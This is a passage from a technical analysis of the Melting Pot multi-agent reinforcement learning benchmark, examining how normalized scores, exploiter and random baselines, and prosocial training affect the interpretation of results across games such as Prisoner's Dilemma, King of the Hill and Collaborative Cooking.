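| Prosocial OPRE | 5.5 | 0.07 | n/a | n/a | 206.2 | 0.42 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 6.0 | 0.08 | n/a | n/a | 251.7 | 0.85 |
| Exploiter | 55.7 | 1.00 | −991.1 | 0.00 | 268.0 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.9 | 0.00 | −990.6 | 0.00 | 247.8 | 0.81 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, one focal agent joins seven bots that nearly always cooperate. The random agent scores lowest (1.9) and the exploiter highest (55.7), so the scale works as intended. A3C scores 30.9, which normalizes to (30.9 − 1.9) / (55.7 − 1.9) = 29.0 / 53.8, or 0.54. Prosocial A3C's normalized score is 3.8 / 53.8, or 0.07, barely better than random.

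Even here, the exploiter's score is only a rough upper limit. No encounter pays more than 4, so the exploiter must have averaged about 14 encounters per episode, but a better agent might have managed more. The exploiter also has an advantage that no other agent can have. Its bots have always cooperated, so it can start collecting red items immediately. A newcomer has to spend time finding out whether it has joined these bots or the ones in scenario 5, which cooperate until somebody defects on them and then defect for the rest of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues make a similar point about the 2022 version of the game. They note that defecting throughout earns the most against unconditional cooperators, but an agent under test doesn't know that it is playing with them. A score of 1.0 in every scenario may therefore be out of reach for any single agent with no previous experience of the bots.

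In King of the Hill, two teams of four compete for the hill, an area in the middle of the map. Players shoot paint, and a team holds the hill while at least 80% of it is in the team's colour. Each member gains 1 point for every step their team holds the hill and loses 1 for every step the opponents hold it. In scenario 1, a focal team plays a team of bots. The exploiters averaged −991.1 in an episode of 1,000 steps, so the bots held the hill for almost the whole episode. This was the lowest return of all, half a point below random play. V-MPO, which had not trained against these bots, averaged 627.8.

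V-MPO therefore gets 1.0 and the exploiter 0. V-MPO was clearly the best agent in the group, but its score doesn't show how much better an agent could do, and the maximum is close to 1,000. In scenario 0, against a different team of bots, V-MPO also gets 1.0 for a return of −3.2, which is a draw.

The other agents' scores depend on V-MPO being in the comparison. Without it, A3C becomes the best agent and its score rises from 0.06 to 1.00, even though its team still loses nearly every step. Scaling from random to exploiter wouldn't help, because the exploiter scores 0.5 points below the random agent. V-MPO's score would then be 1,618.4 / (−0.5), or about −3,237.

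(The raw results include prosocial A3C here, although zero-sum games aren't supposed to have prosocial versions. Its returns are mostly close to random, as we would expect.)

In the cooking scenario, the problem is instead the floor, which is the worst agent's score. One focal agent joins three bots that can cook. None of the six trained agents learned to cook, and all scored 0 in self-play. They still earned up to 252.7 in this scenario because the bots cooked and the focal agent evidently shared the reward. V-MPO earned the least, 161.5, far below the random agent's 247.8. The random agent's normalized score is therefore (247.8 − 161.5) / (268.0 − 161.5) = 86.3 / 106.5, or 0.81.

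A3C did only slightly better than random, even though its score of 0.85 looks strong. It covered 4.4 of the 20.2 points between the random and exploiter scores, or 0.22. On the same scale, OPRE would have a negative score.

In 2022 the random agent even outscored every other agent in scenario 0 of the cooking games. Agapiou and colleagues explain that it stayed out of the competent bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

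Across the whole 2021 release, the random agent's score was more reliable as a lower bound than the exploiter's was as an upper bound. At least one agent scored below random in 12 of the 82 scenarios with bots, in two cases by a hundredth of a point. Eleven of these were in the cooking games, the two team contests (King of the Hill and Capture the Flag) or the eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors. The other was in *Territory: Open*, a land-claiming game, where prosocial A3C got 7.1 and the random agent 7.5. In 30 of the 82 scenarios, at least one agent that had never encountered the bots outscored the exploiter that had trained with them.

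### Why exploiters fail

Leibo and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that some bots are too good to learn from. If a beginner's team loses the hill within seconds whatever the beginner does, the same stream of −1s follows every action, and the critic soon learns to predict it. The advantage, which drives A3C's updates, is then close to zero for good and bad actions alike. In self-play the opponents are beginners too, so a small improvement wins a few steps on the hill, and the opponents become harder to beat only as they learn alongside the agent. Leibo and colleagues call this a gentler curriculum and use it to explain why exploiters did badly in King of the Hill and in *Running with Scissors*, the two-player version of rock-paper-scissors.

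The King of the Hill results support this explanation only weakly. Exploiters are A3C agents, so the fair comparison is with A3C agents trained in self-play. In scenario 1, those agents scored −895.0, only 96 points better than the exploiters. V-MPO scored another 1,523 points higher, although it and self-play A3C both had the gentler curriculum. The exploiters may have done poorly in this game mostly because they used A3C.

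*Commons Harvest: Closed* is better evidence, although Leibo and colleagues don't cite it for this point. Apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend by shooting intruders. In scenario 2, four focal agents join twelve bots that are quick to shoot. The exploiters and the self-play agents were both trained with A3C and differed only in their co-players during training. The exploiters collected 0.0 apples, no more than random agents did, while the self-play agents collected 44.0 each.

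In *Running with Scissors*, the exploiters learned to beat opponents that always make the same choice, with returns of 0.37 to 0.39. They got 0.00 both against an opponent that might favour any of the three choices and against one that watches the agent and tries to counter it. OPRE scored a perfect 1.0 in both of these cases because it had the best return, but its returns were only 0.06 and 0.02. In the second case, the whole scale covered a difference of only 0.02 points.

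The second explanation is that exploiters are selfish, which hurts them in games that need cooperation. *Commons Harvest: Open* is a 16-player game in which the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples are left within two squares of it:

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.5% | 200 steps |
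| One | 0.1% | 1,000 steps (a whole episode) |
| None | 0 | Never |

If players take every apple in a patch, the apples there never grow back. Leaving the last apple makes sense only if everybody else leaves it too, so self-interested agents learn to take it. In scenario 0, fourteen focal agents share the orchard with two bots that over-harvest and often shoot. The exploiters collected 16.1 apples each, the same as A3C agents that had never trained with the bots. Prosocial V-MPO agents collected 24.5. Training with the bots didn't help the exploiters because the larger problem for each one was over-harvesting by the other thirteen.

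In this game, a full group of random agents collected 30.0 apples each, nearly twice as many as groups of self-interested agents (16.1 to 16.3), presumably because random agents pick too slowly to destroy the patches. The random agents' score, which serves as the floor, is therefore well above the scores of three of the trained agents in the self-play comparison.

Clean Up has the same difficulty. When three of the seven players are bots that never clean, someone else has to clean, but no exploiter gains enough from doing so, and the exploiters scored 0.0.

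Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters which share reward within their group might give a better ceiling in such games. Of the 30 scenarios in which another agent beat the exploiter, a prosocial agent had the highest raw return in nine: four in Clean Up, four in the open and two-player-defence versions of Commons Harvest, and one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shared reward could plausibly raise the ceiling in those nine. In the other 21, the best agent was self-interested, so selfishness can't be the main reason the exploiter fell short.

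### Exploiters in 2022

Agapiou and colleagues didn't adopt this remedy. They kept the exploiters self-interested, but trained them with ACB or OPRE for the full billion steps. They list 16 scenarios in which an exploiter was no better than the random agent.

| Game | Scenarios | The bots |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 1 | Three players that eat and never clean |
| Collaborative Cooking (Asymmetric, Circuit, Cramped and Figure Eight) | 2 in each | One player that never moves |
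| Commons Harvest: Closed | 3 | Players that shoot, and that harvest sustainably once they control a room |
| King of the Hill | 0, 1, 3 | Trained teams, some of which attack opponents at their starting point |
| Predator Prey: Random Forest | 3 | Five predators and seven prey, alongside one focal prey |
| Running with Scissors: Repeated | 0 to 4 | Opponents whose choices vary between or within episodes |
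| Territory: Inside Out | 1 | Four aggressive neighbours around one focal player |

Most of these fit one of the two explanations from 2021, but the cooking scenarios don't. A bot that stands still can't outplay anyone, and selfishness doesn't hurt an agent that could do the whole job alone. The likelier obstacle is exploration, because an exploiter with an idle partner has to discover the entire recipe by chance, without help. Earlier studies of such cooking games usually gave agents extra rewards during training to guide them through the recipe. Agapiou and colleagues left these out to treat all games alike, and they say this makes the game very hard to learn.

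Agapiou and colleagues report replacing the exploiter in only one game, *Running with Scissors*. ACB exploiters had failed in the five scenarios where the opponent's choice varies. An OPRE exploiter then did well in them, so the bots were beatable and ACB was the limiting factor. OPRE was a natural choice because its developers had designed it around this kind of game. We don't know whether a different algorithm would also have succeeded where the other 11 exploiters failed.

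Where an exploiter does no better than random, the best baseline usually becomes the top of the scale. Agapiou and colleagues warn that the normalized scores then look artificially high. Their list probably understates how often a baseline sets the top of the scale, because it includes only exploiters that failed completely. It would omit a 2022 exploiter that beat the random agent but lost to a baseline. The 2021 release had eight such complete failures, but other agents outscored the exploiter in 30 scenarios.

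The random agent also beat some of the trained agents in two Territory scenarios, where players earn reward by claiming walls. In one of them, all eight bots do nothing. Players can claim a wall just by touching it, so a random agent that nobody disturbs will earn some reward.

### The Coins artefact

In the cooking games the random agent does too well. In Coins it does so badly that everyone else looks good.

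Two players collect coins in a room, and each coin is equally likely to match either player's colour. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if it matches the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both players gain if they collect only their own colour. If both take everything, each coin that one player takes lowers the other's score by 1 on average, since half of the coins lower it by 2 and the rest have no effect on it.

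Suppose neither player pays attention to colour, and one of them gets a share $s$ of all the coins. Its average return per coin is

$$s \times 1 - (1 - s) \times 1 = 2s - 1$$

A player that collects half of the coins breaks even. A random agent wanders while its partner collects nearly all of them, so its share $s$ is close to 0 and its return is close to −1 per coin.

In an episode with 200 coins, a player that collects half of them ends with 0, while a random agent that collects 10 by chance ends with 10 − 190 = −180. If the best agent in the comparison has a return of 5, the player with 0 gets a normalized score of 180 / 185, or 0.97. An agent that learned nothing about cooperation could therefore get a nearly perfect score, even though two players who each collected only their own colour could have earned 100 apiece.

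Agapiou and colleagues report this pattern in every Coins scenario. The random agent's return was so negative that all the baselines seemed to perform well by comparison. But when the researchers watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

### How to check a normalized score

All of these problems are visible in the raw returns or in the agents' behaviour. Before relying on a normalized score, a reader can check it as follows:

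1. Find the worst and best agents in the scenario. If they are the random agent and the exploiter, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the score shows how much of the distance between them an agent covered.
2. If the exploiter isn't the best, or there isn't one, read 1.0 as "best of this group" and look at the raw return. It may be a draw, as in King of the Hill.
3. If the random agent isn't the worst, work out its normalized score and compare the other agents with that instead of with 0. In the cooking example, the real starting point is 0.81.
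4. Compare the gap between best and worst with the variation between training runs. The 2021 results come from one run per game, so a gap of 0.02 can't support a ranking.
5. If the random agent is far below everyone else, recalculate with a more sensible floor. In Coins this could be the return of two players who ignore colour, which is about 0.
6. Check the self-play score and, if possible, watch some episodes. An agent that never produced a meal in training probably didn't earn its 0.85 by cooking.

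## Measuring the gap to the exploiters in the 2021 results

V-MPO had the highest average normalized score across the 2021 suite, followed by OPRE and then A3C. Leibo and colleagues report that the three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, where players' interests only partly conflict. V-MPO was ahead in competitive games such as King of the Hill.

### What lies behind the ranking

We can use the raw returns to check how much this order depends on particular games. The table below averages the normalized scores over the 82 scenarios with bots, weighting each of the 21 games equally. The four competitive games are King of the Hill, Capture the Flag, and the two-player and eight-player versions of Running with Scissors.

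| Agent | All 21 games | Four competitive games | Other 17 games | All except King of the Hill | All except two-player Running with Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| OPRE | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| A3C | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Outside the competitive games, the three agents score almost the same. V-MPO ranks first only because of King of the Hill; without that game, OPRE catches up. OPRE ranks second only because it received two perfect scores for tiny returns in two-player Running with Scissors. Without that game, it falls slightly behind A3C. With only one training run per game, margins this small are weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

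The algorithms have similar averages overall but also differ widely in individual games. A3C averages 0.79 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 0.64 for V-MPO, but in *Commons Harvest: Closed* A3C averages 0.50 and V-MPO 1.00.

The results also depend on how the scenarios are weighted. If every scenario counts equally, King of the Hill has six times the weight of a game with one scenario, and V-MPO's lead over OPRE grows from 0.04 to 0.08. Leibo and colleagues warn that ranking agents by skill is complicated and depends on how much each scenario contributes to the total. They call their own ranking a simple evaluation that is "far from the only option".

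This is presumably why they also published Elo ratings, one set for the competitive games and one for the rest. Elo comes from chess and rates players by who beats whom. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, A's expected share of the points is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a player who is 200 points ahead should take about 76% of them. In Melting Pot, a "match" would be a comparison of two agents' returns in the same scenario. Unlike an average, Elo ignores the size of a win, so V-MPO gets no extra credit for beating OPRE by 1,570 points in a King of the Hill scenario. Counted this way, V-MPO beat OPRE in only 11 of the 20 competitive scenarios, although its average score in those games was twice as high.

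### Rock, paper, scissors

In most games, a poor self-play score is a warning that the agents haven't learned much. Running with Scissors gives no such warning because it is zero-sum: whatever one player wins, the other loses. The payoff matrix $A$ satisfies $A^T = -A$, so if two players carry items with weights $v$ and $w$, their rewards add up to

$$v^T A\,w + w^T A\,v = 0$$

During training, every player belongs to the group whose returns are averaged, so the average is always zero, whether the agents are experts or act at random. All the agents scored 0.00 in self-play in both versions of the game.

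The test scenarios can show a difference because the average excludes the bots' losses. The table gives the returns against bots that always make the same choice, which are the easiest opponents to exploit.

| Version and bots' choice | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Random | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player, rock | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| Two-player, paper | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.38 |
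| Two-player, scissors | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.37 |
| Eight-player, rock | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Eight-player, paper | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Eight-player, scissors | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

A win pays less than 1 here because players start with one item of each kind and can't play a pure strategy. If an agent picks up $n$ papers and the bot picks up $m$ rocks, the agent's reward is

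$$\frac{n}{n+3} \times \frac{m}{m+3}$$

A win with five items each would give a reward of 25/64, or 0.39. The two-player exploiters earned about that much per episode, and OPRE's best return was less than a fifth of it.

In the eight-player version, *Arena Running with Scissors*, four focal agents join four bots. When two focal agents meet, one gains what the other loses, so only encounters with bots affect the group's score. The focal agents do best by collecting the winning item, avoiding each other and going after the bots.

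As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploiters could collect the right item from the start, while a newcomer has to look first, and in the two-player game it sees only an area of 5 by 5 squares. We can allow for this by averaging over the three kinds of bot. An agent that always collects paper will win against rock, draw with paper and lose to scissors, for an average of zero. Any other fixed mixture of items also averages zero, provided that the bots all commit equally strongly. A positive average therefore suggests that the agent adapts to its opponent.

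In the two-player game, OPRE averages 0.05, V-MPO 0.00 and A3C −0.01, compared with 0.38 for the exploiters. In the eight-player game, V-MPO averages 0.06 and OPRE and A3C both average 0.01, compared with 0.61 for the exploiters. OPRE seems to have adapted a little in the two-player game and V-MPO a little in the eight-player game, but A3C didn't adapt in either.

Agents that had played rock-paper-scissors for a billion steps may have failed to beat an opponent that only plays rock because they rarely met one in training. Leibo and colleagues point out that agents can do well in a test only if self-play has explored behaviour similar to that of the bots. A training partner that always played rock would soon start losing to paper and switch. If the partners mix their choices evenly, every choice earns zero on average, so an agent gains nothing by scouting or by committing to one item. It may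 become hard to beat without learning how to beat others. This explanation fits the results, but the 2021 experiments didn't test it directly.

### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams of four compete and can shoot paint, as in King of the Hill. A team scores by carrying the opponents' flag back to its own base while its own flag is there.

| Scenario | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Random | Exploiter |
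|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: focal team against A3C bots | −12.8 | −12.8 | −12.3 | −12.9 | −1.8 |
| 1: focal team against V-MPO bots | −14.4 | −14.3 | −14.6 | −14.2 | −2.6 |
| 2: one focal agent in a team of A3C bots | −3.8 | −3.7 | −4.1 | −3.8 | 5.7 |
| 3: one focal agent in a team of V-MPO bots | −3.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | −3.6 | 5.5 |

The trained agents' returns are nearly the same as the random agent's, which suggests that the trained agents had learned almost nothing about the game. If we compared them only with the exploiters, the result would look like a dramatic failure to generalize. As in Running with Scissors, we couldn't tell from their self-play score of 0.0 how little they had learned.

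Rare rewards are the likely obstacle. Agapiou and colleagues note that random play seldom captures a flag. If neither untrained team captures one, no agent gets any reward to learn from. When the designers trained the bots, they avoided this problem by adding rewards for intermediate steps: 1 point for shooting an opponent, 2 for shooting the opponents' flag carrier, 3 for returning a dropped flag, 5 for picking up the opponents' flag and 25 for capturing it. The focal agents received only the game's own reward.

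The exploiters had no extra rewards either, yet they learned to play well enough to lose only narrowly in scenarios 0 and 1. Their opponents probably helped. Bots that regularly capture flags give a beginner a reason to defend, because every capture it prevents saves its team points. Agents in self-play can't learn to defend this way if none of them can capture a flag.

In scenarios 2 and 3, the focal agent has three bots as teammates and plays against four bots of the same kind. If the focal agent were as good as the bot it replaced, the teams would be equally strong and its expected return would be 0. The exploiters were therefore better than the bots they replaced, while the trained agents helped their team about as much as a player choosing actions at random.

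### King of the Hill

In King of the Hill, where a team scores for every step it holds the hill, Agapiou and colleagues say that agents start learning through self-play without extra rewards. The results support this, at least for V-MPO.

| Scenario | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: against V-MPO bots, ordinary reward | −969.5 | −978.2 | −3.2 | −990.4 |
| 1: against A3C bots, special reward | −895.0 | −942.4 | 627.8 | −991.1 |
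| 2: against V-MPO bots, special reward | −976.5 | −987.6 | −155.9 | −990.6 |
| 3: with teammates like the bots in 0 | −535.4 | −547.7 | −55.4 | −607.9 |
| 4: with teammates like the bots in 1 | −44.6 | −12.2 | 402.4 | −105.6 |
| 5: with teammates like the bots in 2 | −598.7 | −630.7 | −38.9 | −661.4 |

Bots received the "special reward" for shooting an opponent out of the game while their own team held the hill. In scenario 2, this produced bots that wait at the other team's starting point and shoot players as they appear.

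V-MPO was far ahead of the other agents in all six scenarios. But in scenario 0 it only drew with bots that the designers had trained with the same algorithm and reward, so it was more or less playing against itself. In scenarios 3 and 5 it did slightly worse than the bot it replaced.

V-MPO agents did best in the two scenarios with A3C bots, so the V-MPO bots in the other four scenarios can't be the main reason for their lead. Those bots might have given the agents an advantage if the agents had met similar play in training.

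In scenario 1, the A3C agents under test lost to bots that used the same algorithm but had trained on the special reward. The bots held the hill for at least 895 of the 1,000 steps on average. A3C can evidently produce a strong team, but it didn't do so when it trained on the game's ordinary reward. It might have done so with PopArt, which only V-MPO had in 2021.

### Collaborative Cooking

In Collaborative Cooking, the self-play scores of 0 show that the agents had no cooking skills to transfer to new partners. A low score in a test scenario therefore can't be evidence that they overfitted to the partners they trained with.

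The recipe they failed to discover is long. According to *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which used the same game, the players have to put three tomatoes in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, pour the soup into it and deliver it. Delivering a soup earns 20 points. In that work, players also earned 1 point for each tomato they put in the pot and 1 for filling the dish.

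Two scenarios from 2021, each with three focal agents and one bot, show how much the test returns depended on the bots:

| Kitchen | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Random | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passable: one player can do every step | 108.9 | 107.5 | 67.3 | 108.8 | 118.3 |
| Impassable: a counter separates the players | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |

In the passable kitchen, the bot makes soup by itself and everyone benefits, even if the other three players act at random. V-MPO agents lowered the return by more than a third, presumably by getting in the way. In the impassable kitchen, the bot needs help and gets almost none. If each soup is worth 20 points to every player, a return of 0.2 is one soup in a hundred episodes. The exploiters trained with a competent bot and still made fewer than two soups per episode.

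Later work has tried to improve the training. *CoDreamer* (2024) used two cooking maps and two other Melting Pot games to train agents that learn a predictive model of the game, with everyone's rewards added together. The agents clearly outscored a standard method, and those that could also communicate did better still. However, the scores combine all four games and the experiment left out the test scenarios, so the results don't show whether such agents could cook with a stranger.

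### Chemistry: Branched Chain Reaction

In this game, the gap is reversed. Players carry molecules around a map and earn reward when certain reactions take place. The reactions form a chain with two branches, each using products from the other. If the players run one branch too often, they use up molecules needed to keep the chain going. Each bot specializes in one branch, so the focal agents have to keep the two in balance.

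| Condition | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 30.6 | 5.1 | 177.6 | n/a |
| 0: half the players are bots that run branch X | 24.5 | 4.1 | 100.8 | 85.0 |
| 1: half the players are bots that run branch Y | 12.5 | 4.6 | 81.8 | 59.4 |
| 2: one bot joins the focal agents | 18.3 | 4.8 | 127.8 | 91.1 |
| 3: focal agents visit a group of bots | 19.8 | 3.8 | 56.5 | 20.4 |

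V-MPO beat the exploiter in every scenario, by 19% in scenario 0 and by a factor of nearly three in scenario 3.

The A3C column helps to explain this, because the exploiters are also A3C agents. In scenarios 0 to 2, training with the bots gave A3C three to five times the return it got from self-play training, but V-MPO's advantage in learning the game was larger. The exploiter's return is a fair estimate of what A3C can achieve when it trains with the bots, but it is much too low as an upper limit for all agents.

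V-MPO may have failed to generalize even though its normalized score is 1.0 in all four scenarios. Its return fell from 177.6 in self-play to between 56.5 and 127.8 with the bots. Part of the drop is probably unavoidable, since bots that run only one branch make the game harder for any agent. Finding out how much would require training V-MPO directly on these scenarios.

### Telling the causes apart

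A gap between a trained agent and an exploiter can mean that the agent never learned the game or that it learned skills that don't work with strangers. The lack of a gap can mean that the exploiter was weak. The self-play score and the two reference scores usually separate these cases:

| Cause | Self-play score | Return in the scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not learned | About the same as random | No better than random, apart from what the bots contribute | All agents in Collaborative Cooking |
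| Learned but not transferred | Well above random | Far below an exploiter that did well | A3C in *Territory: Rooms*, scenario 1 |
| Reference score too low | Well above random | Above the exploiter | V-MPO in Branched Chain Reaction |

In *Territory: Rooms*, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from the walls they claim. A3C agents earned 236.3 each in self-play, so they had learned to do this. In scenario 1, a single A3C agent joined eight aggressive bots and earned only 27.3, while a random agent earned 1.8. The exploiter earned 273.4 in the same scenario, so a good score was possible against these bots.

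The self-play column is useless for zero-sum games, so another measure has to replace it. In Capture the Flag, a researcher could test a trained team against a team of random agents. If the trained team won easily, it would have learned something that it failed to use against the bots. If it drew, it probably hadn't learned the game.

The same check wouldn't work in Running with Scissors. A random opponent collects about equal numbers of rocks, papers and scissors, and every strategy earns zero on average against an even mixture. The opponent must have an exploitable weakness, such as always choosing rock. To test whether agents are learning to exploit opponents, a researcher would therefore need to build predictable opponents for use during training, separate from the bots in the test.

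## Testing cooperation with strangers: agents trained on shared reward

Prosocial agents, which trained on the average reward of their group, usually earned more than self-interested agents when each type played with its own kind, but usually earned less among strangers. The pattern is clearest in four of the 2021 "in the Matrix" games (Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Chicken, and Bach or Stravinsky). Comparing the prosocial and self-interested versions of three algorithms gives 12 comparisons in self-play and 48 in scenarios with bots. The prosocial version had the higher return in 9 of the 12 self-play comparisons but in only 6 of the 48 with bots.

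Leibo and colleagues attribute the prosocial agents' low test returns to overfitting: the agents learn only cooperative strategies in self-play, so defectors can exploit them in the tests. The raw returns support this explanation in several scenarios. But prosocial agents also earned little among bots that always cooperate and so would not exploit them.

### Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt

The tables give the focal per-capita returns for A3C and OPRE. Both games have eight players.

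**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| Test | Focal players | A3C | Prosocial A3C | OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 7.1 | 22.8 | n/a | 0.9 |
| 0: bots cooperate | 1 | 30.9 | 5.7 | 28.2 | 5.5 | 55.7 | 1.9 |
| 1: bots cooperate | 6 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| 2: bots defect | 6 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| 3: bots seek out cooperators | 4 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
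| 4: bots retaliate after two defections | 1 | 52.3 | 8.7 | 46.8 | 7.5 | 60.8 | 5.0 |
| 5: bots retaliate after one defection | 1 | 32.9 | 9.1 | 30.5 | 7.9 | 36.8 | 5.4 |

**Stag Hunt**

| Test | Focal players | A3C | Prosocial A3C | OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8 | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | n/a | 1.2 |
| 0: bots play stag | 1 | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
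| 1: bots play hare | 1 | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |
| 2: bots play stag until a partner plays hare | 2 | 39.3 | 24.0 | 40.4 | 27.7 | 53.8 | 4.0 |

In Prisoner's Dilemma self-play, prosocial A3C scored 20.0 and self-interested A3C scored 7.1. But when a single agent joined seven cooperators, the prosocial agent scored 5.7 and the self-interested agent scored 30.9.

We can use the rules to check what the agents were doing in self-play. Leibo and colleagues say that an episode typically has four rounds, in which the players return to the map at about the same time, collect items and meet. Every encounter sends one player out, so eight players can have at most seven encounters in a round. Since each encounter involves two players, that comes to 14 / 8 = 1.75 encounters per player in a round, or 7 in an episode. An encounter gives each player 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone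 defects, so each player would score about 21 or about 7 in an episode.

The prosocial groups earned 20.0 and 22.8, and the self-interested groups earned 7.1, so the prosocial agents must have cooperated almost all the time and the self-interested agents must have defected almost all the time. A3C therefore didn't need any social skill to earn 30.9 among cooperators. It could keep defecting, as it did in its own group, and earn 4 per encounter instead of 1.

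(We can't use this count for Stag Hunt. Prosocial OPRE's 41.6 would take at least 41.6 encounters per episode, because two stag players earn only 8 between them. Eight players who each sit out 200 steps after a loss can lose at most 40 times in 1,000 steps. Players in that game were apparently out for less time than the general rule says.)

### Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky

In Chicken, prosocial A3C earned 23.8 in self-play and self-interested A3C earned 15.6. When a single agent was placed with seven bots that always play dove, the prosocial agent earned 26.4, slightly more than in self-play, while the self-interested agent earned 70.2. A hawk gets 5 from meeting a dove, whereas another dove would get 3, and the hawk then stays on the map to find the next dove.

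The two versions did about equally well against hawks. When five focal agents shared the map with three hawks, prosocial A3C earned 11.1 and A3C earned 11.9. A player that meets a hawk gets 2 by playing dove and nothing by playing hawk, so even a selfish player should give way.

Bach or Stravinsky is a coordination game in which half the players prefer Bach and half prefer Stravinsky. If two players from opposite halves choose the same composer, the one who prefers that composer gets 3 and the other gets 2. They both get nothing if they choose differently.

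| Test | A3C | Prosocial A3C | OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | n/a | 0.4 |
| 0: one visitor, bots choose Bach | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 1: one visitor, bots choose Stravinsky | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.4 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial agents' failure to generalize looks more like a failure to follow the local convention than like exploitation. They matched the self-interested agents in self-play but did much worse with the Bach bots. Leibo and colleagues give this game and Stag Hunt as their examples of overfitting through exploitation, but Bach or Stravinsky has no defection. A bot that insists on Bach also gets nothing when the visitor chooses Stravinsky, so it can't profit from the visitor's mistake.

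### Where exploitation explains the loss

The explanation fits Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios 2 and 3 best. A cooperator that meets a defector gets no reward and sits out 200 steps, while the defector gets a reward of 4 and looks for another partner.

In scenario 2, six focal agents share the map with two defectors. Suppose all six cooperate, and in each round $k$ of them go out after meeting another focal agent, while the bots eliminate the rest. Only the encounters between focal agents pay, and each of those gives the focal group 6 points, or 1 point per focal player. Over four rounds, the focal per-capita return is therefore

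$$\bar{R} \approx 4k$$

Prosocial A3C's return of 6.3 implies that $k$ is about 1.6. The two defectors would then have eliminated more than four of the six cooperators in a typical round. This wiped out the whole benefit of cooperating, since six self-interested agents earned 7.4 in the same scenario.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that the focal agents should avoid the defectors and meet each other instead. If they did this perfectly, $k$ would be 5 and the return about 20. Even the exploiters, which had trained with these bots, got only 7.8.

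The bots in scenario 3 do more harm to cooperators. They trained on the game's ordinary reward alongside specialist cooperators and defectors, and learned to look for partners who were picking up green items. Prosocial A3C earned 3.2 there and prosocial OPRE earned 3.3, both about 85% less than in self-play. Self-interested agents earned slightly more than in self-play.

In Stag Hunt, the explanation fits scenario 1, where one agent visits seven hare players. If $s$ is the share of stag items that a player carries, its reward is

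$$r_{\text{self}} = 4\,s_{\text{self}}\,s_{\text{other}} + 2\,(1 - s_{\text{self}})$$

Among hare players, $s_{\text{other}}$ is 0, so a visitor carrying only stag items gets nothing and one carrying only hare items gets 2 per encounter. Prosocial A3C earned 6.6, while self-interested A3C earned 28.6. Prosocial OPRE, which had the best self-play score, earned 2.4, about one point more than the random agent.

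"Exploited" is slightly inaccurate here, because a hare player gets 2 whatever its partner does and so takes no points from the stag player. It benefits only from having the higher reward, which keeps it on the map.

The two games would also need different fixes. In Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent that meets a hare player does better by playing hare too. The pair's average reward is then 2, compared with 1 if the agent plays stag. The agent's training objective already favours the right response, so it probably lacks only experience, and adding a few hare players to the training group might be enough to teach it.

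In the Prisoner's Dilemma, training with defectors might not help prosocial agents. If defectors belonged to the training group, their rewards would count towards the average, so a prosocial agent would still prefer to cooperate with them and would learn to do so even as they exploited it. To learn to defend itself, it would have to exclude the defectors' rewards from its objective or train at least partly on its own reward. The agents' lack of experience with defectors may be common to both games, but it causes the problem only in Stag Hunt.

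### Low scores among cooperators

The bots in Prisoner's Dilemma scenario 0 could not have exploited the prosocial agents, because all seven bots nearly always cooperate. The same is true in scenarios 4 and 5 as long as nothing triggers the bots' retaliation. Prosocial agents probably didn't trigger it. Accidental defections should have reduced their reward more with the less forgiving bots, but prosocial A3C earned 9.1 with those bots and 8.7 with the more forgiving ones.

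The published results don't include the number of encounters each agent had, so what follows is inference from the rules and the returns.

Self-interested A3C earned more than five times as much reward as prosocial A3C. The higher reward for defection can explain only a small part of this gap, because against a pure cooperator, a defector gets only a third more than a cooperator (4 versus 3).

Most of the gap must therefore come from the number of encounters. An encounter with a pure cooperator gives a reward of at least 3, whatever the player carries, so a return of 5.7 means fewer than two such encounters in the episode. Self-interested A3C must have had about eight. These counts don't explain why a prosocial visitor met so few partners when it averaged nearly seven encounters with the agents it trained with.

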